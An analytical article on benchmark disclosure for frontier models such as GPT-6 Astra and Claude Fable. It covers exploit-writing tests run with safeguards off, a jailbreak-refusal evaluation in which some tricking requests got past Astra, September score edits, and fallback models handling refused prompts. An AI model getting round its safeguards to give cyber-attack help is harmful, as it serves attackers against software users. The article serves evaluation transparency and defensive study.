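When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, it cited the model's 100% score on ExploitBench as part of the evidence. Two days later, OpenAI listed the same score among Astra's achievements in the opening of its launch announcement, next to the model's scores in mathematics and puzzle games.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
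| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| OpenAI's version of ExploitBench with flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% |

OpenAI doesn't explain in either post what the ExploitBench percentage measures. It is probably the average share of the 16 capabilities achieved per flaw, rather than the share of flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution, since 78.5% doesn't correspond to a whole number of flaws out of 41. The distinction hardly matters for Astra, because a model with every capability on every flaw has also achieved arbitrary code execution on all of them.

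A perfect score leaves no room to measure a stronger model or a better scaffold. It may also overstate Astra's skill, because the flaws were public and Astra may have seen write-ups of them in training. OpenAI created the newer test for this reason. Astra's 39.0% on the newer test isn't directly comparable with its 100%, because the newer test counts only arbitrary code execution, which some of its 20 flaws may not allow. But the newer test is better evidence that Astra can attack flaws it hasn't read about, and Astra also found and used two flaws nobody had reported.

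Despite these problems, the ExploitBench result is informative as a warning. An attacker might steal the weights or get around the safeguards, so OpenAI was right to test what Astra could do without safeguards.

Few customers can get the performance behind Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, because the released version refuses to write exploits. OpenAI discloses this, and the tested version's lack of safeguards, in the cybersecurity section of the launch announcement, but not beside the score in the opening. Ordinary customers can use Astra to review code and fix flaws. Skill at writing exploits probably helps with that, but ExploitBench doesn't measure how much.

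Security specialists with Daybreak Blue access are the exception. OpenAI notes in its 1 September post that the Astra results there reflect this access rather than the default configuration. The score is a fair guide to what these customers can get, although most of them were still waiting for access at launch.

Using the same score for marketing and safety may encourage stronger tests. A company that expects a high cybersecurity score to attract customers has a reason to find the best settings. It has less reason to do so in biology, where a high score brings restrictions and little publicity. OpenAI's launch tables for Astra include five cybersecurity benchmarks but none of the system card's tests of weapons-related biology.

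### Could strong tests exaggerate the danger?

The main objection to very strong elicitation is that few people who misuse a model will have the evaluator's advantages. ExploitBench gives the model the source code, the official fix and a program that confirms each step of the attack. Someone who wants to steal money may not know which flaw to look for. Lee and Brumley warn against treating their scores as rates of successful real attacks, because an attacker would still have to add a useful payload, avoid detection and make the exploit work on computers with different software versions.

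Most tests also have no defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends test environments in which someone actively tries to stop the attack. A model that makes thousands of noisy attempts could do well in an undefended exercise but be caught quickly in a company's network.

But an evaluation can also miss advantages that a real attacker has. RAND saw one model save time and money by building on the progress of an earlier model that had already broken into part of a system. RAND reports that Claude Code can write and run attack scripts on request. Some non-technical people may find it hard to install, but a chatbot can help them.

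McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at low token budgets are more relevant to ordinary misusers, while results at high budgets are more relevant to well-funded groups. An evaluator can get both from the same runs by recording how many tokens each success took. To estimate what an ordinary misuser could do, the evaluator would also have to test the released product with its safeguards on.

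OpenAI has published part of that estimate. In its tests with requests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%. These refusal rates are more relevant than the 100% on ExploitBench to what someone with an ordinary account could get from the models. They don't show how much harm Astra's answers to the other 8.5% could do, or how often an attacker would succeed after many attempts.

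## What do developers and evaluators disclose about their settings?

Readers need to know the settings behind a score to judge how far it applies to a product. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose some of those settings, mostly in footnotes and system cards. Independent evaluators usually disclose reasoning effort and cost more consistently. Still, few published scores come with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

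### OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI combines a general note under its launch tables with footnotes on particular tests.

| Setting | What OpenAI discloses | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Scores are "the maximum at any effort" | The level behind each score, and the scores at other levels |
| Tools | Labels such as "w/ tools" on a few rows | Which tools the model had |
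| Scaffold | Footnotes on ARC-AGI-3, FrontierCode and a computer-use safety test | The scaffold for most other tests |
| Attempts | Scores for one and four attempts on SRE-Bench | The number of runs behind most scores |
| Limits | The time limit it removed from ExploitGym, and the turn limit on its own exploit test | Token budgets |
| Cost | Prices per token, and minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0 | Cost per task |
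| Safeguards | Off for two exploit benchmarks; results with and without Auto-review for computer-use safety | Their status in most other tests |
| Availability | A warning that ChatGPT may give slightly different output | Which scores a customer can reproduce |

Each score is the best at any effort level, so readers can treat it as an upper limit. They can't tell which level produced it, or whether the same level produced every score in the column. A customer who wants both Astra's mathematics score and its coding score might need a different setting for each. Astra's default effort level is medium, according to Artificial Analysis, and OpenAI's tables don't show how the model performs at that level.

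For ARC-AGI-3, outside data indicate which effort setting produced OpenAI's published score. Forlini reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6%. That matches ARC Prize's result with the Provider Adapter at max effort, while the 99.9% in the published announcement matches its result at high effort. OpenAI probably replaced the max-effort result with the high-effort one. This is consistent with its note, but a reader without ARC Prize's table would naturally assume that the best score came from the highest effort.

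The warning about ChatGPT is even less specific. OpenAI ran some evaluations through its API and others in a research environment that customers can't use. It doesn't say which evaluations it ran where, so programmers can't tell which scores to expect from the API.

OpenAI's footnote on the computer-use safety test is more helpful because it shows why OpenAI chose the setting and which users the result does not describe. OpenAI says it used a simple research scaffold to compare different companies' models, and that error rates may differ in Codex's more complex configuration. It also says Codex users never get the version without confirmations.

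### The September edits

OpenAI also changed some of the scores after publishing the announcement. On 3 September 2026, it put the page online shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and restored it later that afternoon with different figures. It first blamed a bug in its publishing software, then an internet outage. Finally, it said that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that the benchmark figures were unrelated.

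Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found changes to five benchmarks. The last column below comes from a 5 September copy of OpenAI's page.

| Benchmark and model | First version | Later that afternoon | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination benchmark (lower is better), Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Internal hallucination benchmark (lower is better), GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
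| Internal exploit test, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Coding (apparently Terminal-Bench 4.0), Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Forlini found Fable 5.1's mathematics score at 83% on 4 September, so OpenAI may have changed it more than once.

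An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, scaffold and run. The spokesperson added that the company had made fixes so that the numbers were "our best estimate of available model performance". Different research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication, which makes a mix-up plausible.

Random variation is a poor explanation for some of the edits. The two hallucination rates fell together, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, and then returned to exactly their old values, which suggests that OpenAI replaced one set of results with another and then restored the first. Fable 5.1's mathematics score apparently dropped from 36 to 32 correct answers out of 41, which would match the reported 87.8% and 78%. A different run or scaffold could have caused the drop, but OpenAI gave no specific reason for using the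 lower result.

OpenAI said it wanted to undo the change to Sol's exploit score because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level it didn't sell for Sol. The test covers 20 software flaws, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of attempts at each, so readers have to infer it. Sol's scores of 5.5% and 11.5% and Astra's 39.0% all fit ten attempts per flaw. If that is right, Sol succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts in one set and 23 of 200 in the other.

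OpenAI seems to apply the idea of "available" performance to reasoning effort but not to safeguards, since it kept Astra's exploit scores even though ordinary customers can't get that performance.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of *benchmaxxing*, or rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the highest scores. They said a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. They also criticised Astra's system card for giving "barely any details" about the internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

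The number of items would help settle whether the edit from 4.2% to 2% could reflect noise. A change that large could easily happen by chance with 250 independent items, but would be very unlikely to with 5,000.

The benchmark's name may also be misleading. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI describes a test in which Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. This is probably the same test, since 12.2% is about three times 4.2%. If so, the benchmark measures false claims about what the model can do, not factual errors in general.

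Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, which is that settings are still changing just before a launch. He said grading can vary too, because a model used for grading doesn't always give the same result. He would like companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

The Next Web concluded that the edits mostly favoured OpenAI. This is true of the afternoon version, in which Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics was almost ten points wider. But the changes that lasted until 5 September raised Astra's score by only 0.2 points, and those of Anthropic's models by 1.5 to 1.9 points. The edits look more like the result of disorder than of a plan to mislead.

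Rerunning tests and publishing the better results creates the same selection bias as on Chatbot Arena, even if every run is done honestly. Many people also read the announcement while it showed the temporary figures, and the page doesn't list the changes. Chen's proposal would help with both problems.

### Change logs and baselines

OpenAI already keeps change logs for system cards. It corrected Astra's HealthBench values on 22 September, almost three weeks after the launch, and recorded the correction in the card's change log. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log too. Launch announcements probably reach more buyers than system cards do, so they need change logs at least as much.

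Two days after publishing the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic used a change log to correct the effort level reported for the model's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, from max to high. A customer who followed the original label would have paid for extra reasoning and probably got a worse result.

Anthropic also states in that card that, unless otherwise specified, Fable 5's scores are averages over five trials at max effort with default sampling, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog. This is more informative than "the maximum at any effort", because readers know which level to request, but it doesn't show how the model performs at the lower levels that most customers use. Anthropic took its rivals' scores from the rivals' own publications, so those scores may come from different settings.

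The placement of a disclosure can matter as much as its content. xAI and Meta put their disclosures about Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick right beside the scores, though both were brief. Anyone who reads only the opening of OpenAI's Astra announcement sees the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 but not the footnote about the scaffold.

### Scores that include another model's answers

Safeguards create a separate disclosure problem, because evaluators still have to score the questions that safeguards block. Anthropic states in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. For its risk assessments of the previous version, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 rather than Fable 5.1.

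When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, classifiers screened every prompt before it reached the model. Anthropic's own apps sent flagged prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event, so an evaluator who didn't check those events could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Digital Applied reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench fell back to Opus 4.8.

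Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* is a good example of disclosure by an outside evaluator. The company gives the effort level (max), the temperature (1.0), the context window and the output cap. It also says that Opus 4.8 handled any task that Fable 5 refused, and names the four benchmarks where this mattered most.

Other evaluators treat refusals differently, which can change a score considerably. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right, while its safeguards block the other 20. An older model would get 8 of the blocked questions right, and the same model without safeguards would get 12.

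| What happens to the blocked questions | Score | A real case of this treatment |
|---|---|---|
| They count as wrong | 60% | Artificial Analysis, when a refusal ends a coding attempt |
| The older model answers them | 68% | Vals AI, for Fable 5 |
| The same model answers them without safeguards | 72% | OpenAI, for Fable's score on ExploitGym |
| The evaluator leaves them out | 75% | The Agents' Last Exam leaderboard, for Fable 5.2 |

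The 68% is closest to what a user of Anthropic's apps would get. A programmer whose software has no fallback would get 60%.

In footnotes to its Astra announcement, OpenAI discloses how it handled Fable's refusals. It let Opus 5 answer the questions that Fable 5.1 refused on HealthBench Professional, and used Mythos for two other benchmarks. It left Fable out of three life-science benchmarks because the model refused most of the questions. A reader who adds up or averages Fable's column would be mixing different systems.

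Omitted tasks also affected a more recent comparison. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model.

The nine missing tasks are very unlikely to explain Astra's 5.5-point lead. Full marks on them would raise Fable's overall score by 9(1 − s)/122, where s is its score on the other 113 tasks. That could close the gap only if s were about 25% or lower, and even the older Fable 5 scored 48.7% in OpenAI's September table.

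OpenAI also claimed that Astra cost about 5% as much per task as Fable. The effort levels matter more for this claim, since OpenAI ran Astra at xhigh and Fable at max. Anthropic itself says that max often adds little over xhigh, so a Fable customer could probably get a similar score for less money at a lower level, which would narrow the cost gap. OpenAI did name both effort levels, so readers can take them into account, which they couldn't do with the September scores.

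Availability can also change between versions. With GPT-6 Astra, security specialists could get fewer refusals through Daybreak Blue. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to offer reduced cybersecurity refusals at launch only to a smaller group with separate approval for "Daybreak Red", according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A cybersecurity score measured without refusals would therefore apply to fewer customers, even if the developer described the test in the same words.

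### Cost per task

Developers usually publish a price per token, which is a poor guide to the price of a finished task. Fable 5.2's tokens cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra's. Artificial Analysis reports what it costs to run its index of nine evaluations on each model at a stated effort level. The figures below come from its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and its page on Astra.

| | Claude Fable 5.2, max effort with fallback | GPT-6 Astra, max effort |
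|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $40 | $50 |
| Output tokens for the whole index | 275 million | 54.3 million |
| Minutes per task | 44.1 | 19.2 |
| Cost per task | $26.54 | $6.24 |
| Index score | 65 | 57 |

Fable 5.2 costs more than four times as much per task as Astra because it uses far more tokens. Astra's cost depends heavily on reasoning effort. At low effort, it takes 3.6 minutes and costs $1.42 per task, according to Artificial Analysis.

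Token prices can also overstate the difference in cost between two models. The Next Web reports that GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as Sol's at launch, but that a task at maximum effort cost only 75% more.

These averages depend on the tasks in the index, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting a bill. They also need a version number. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, from the time of the launch, gives the model a score of 61 at $1.67 per task on version 4.1.1 of the index. On version 5.0.1, the model scores 57 at $6.24 per task. Artificial Analysis had replaced easier tasks with harder ones, so these changes don't show that Astra got worse or more expensive.

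A new version can also change the ranking. On version 4.1.1, Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 4.5 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 9 September that the two were tied at 53 on a later version, with Astra at about 40% of the cost per task. A buyer who compared Astra's old score of 61 with Fable's new score of 53 would wrongly conclude that Astra led by 8 points.

ARC Prize reports the total cost of each run and labels the scaffold beside each score. It also publishes its testing code and its policy for both scaffolds. These details let readers compare efficiency as well as scores. Among the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both scaffolds, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

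Comparing an AI's cost with a person's also requires choosing whether to count the person's pay or the energy their brain uses. ARC Prize calculates that, at electricity prices, the energy its human testers' brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, about 1/19,000 of the $13 it paid them. Pay is the better comparison for someone deciding whether to hire a person or run a model, since API prices also cover much more than electricity.

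Careful evaluators can still publish conflicting numbers. The Next Web noticed that François Chollet wrote in a post that Astra scored 66% in the Standard harness, while ARC Prize's table lists 62.7%. Because ARC Prize published the full table, readers could tell which figure to use.

### A complete disclosure line

A developer could fit most of this information into a few lines under a score. These lines should include the model, the tasks and every setting needed to repeat the test. They should also include the result at the default effort, since many customers will use that setting. Unknown settings should be marked as unknown, because readers may otherwise assume that the test matched the product.

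The example below does this for Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3, using ARC Prize's published results.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games at high effort, the best-scoring of the six levels tested. It ran once, in ARC Prize's Provider Adapter, with retained reasoning and compaction. Its only tools were the game controls, and it could take up to five times the human baseline of actions on each level. The run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. The exact model snapshot, token cap and production safeguards are not given. Customers can get this setup through the API if their program retains reasoning and uses compaction. At medium effort, the default, the model scored 98.4% for $19,285. In the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at max effort and 38.6% at medium.
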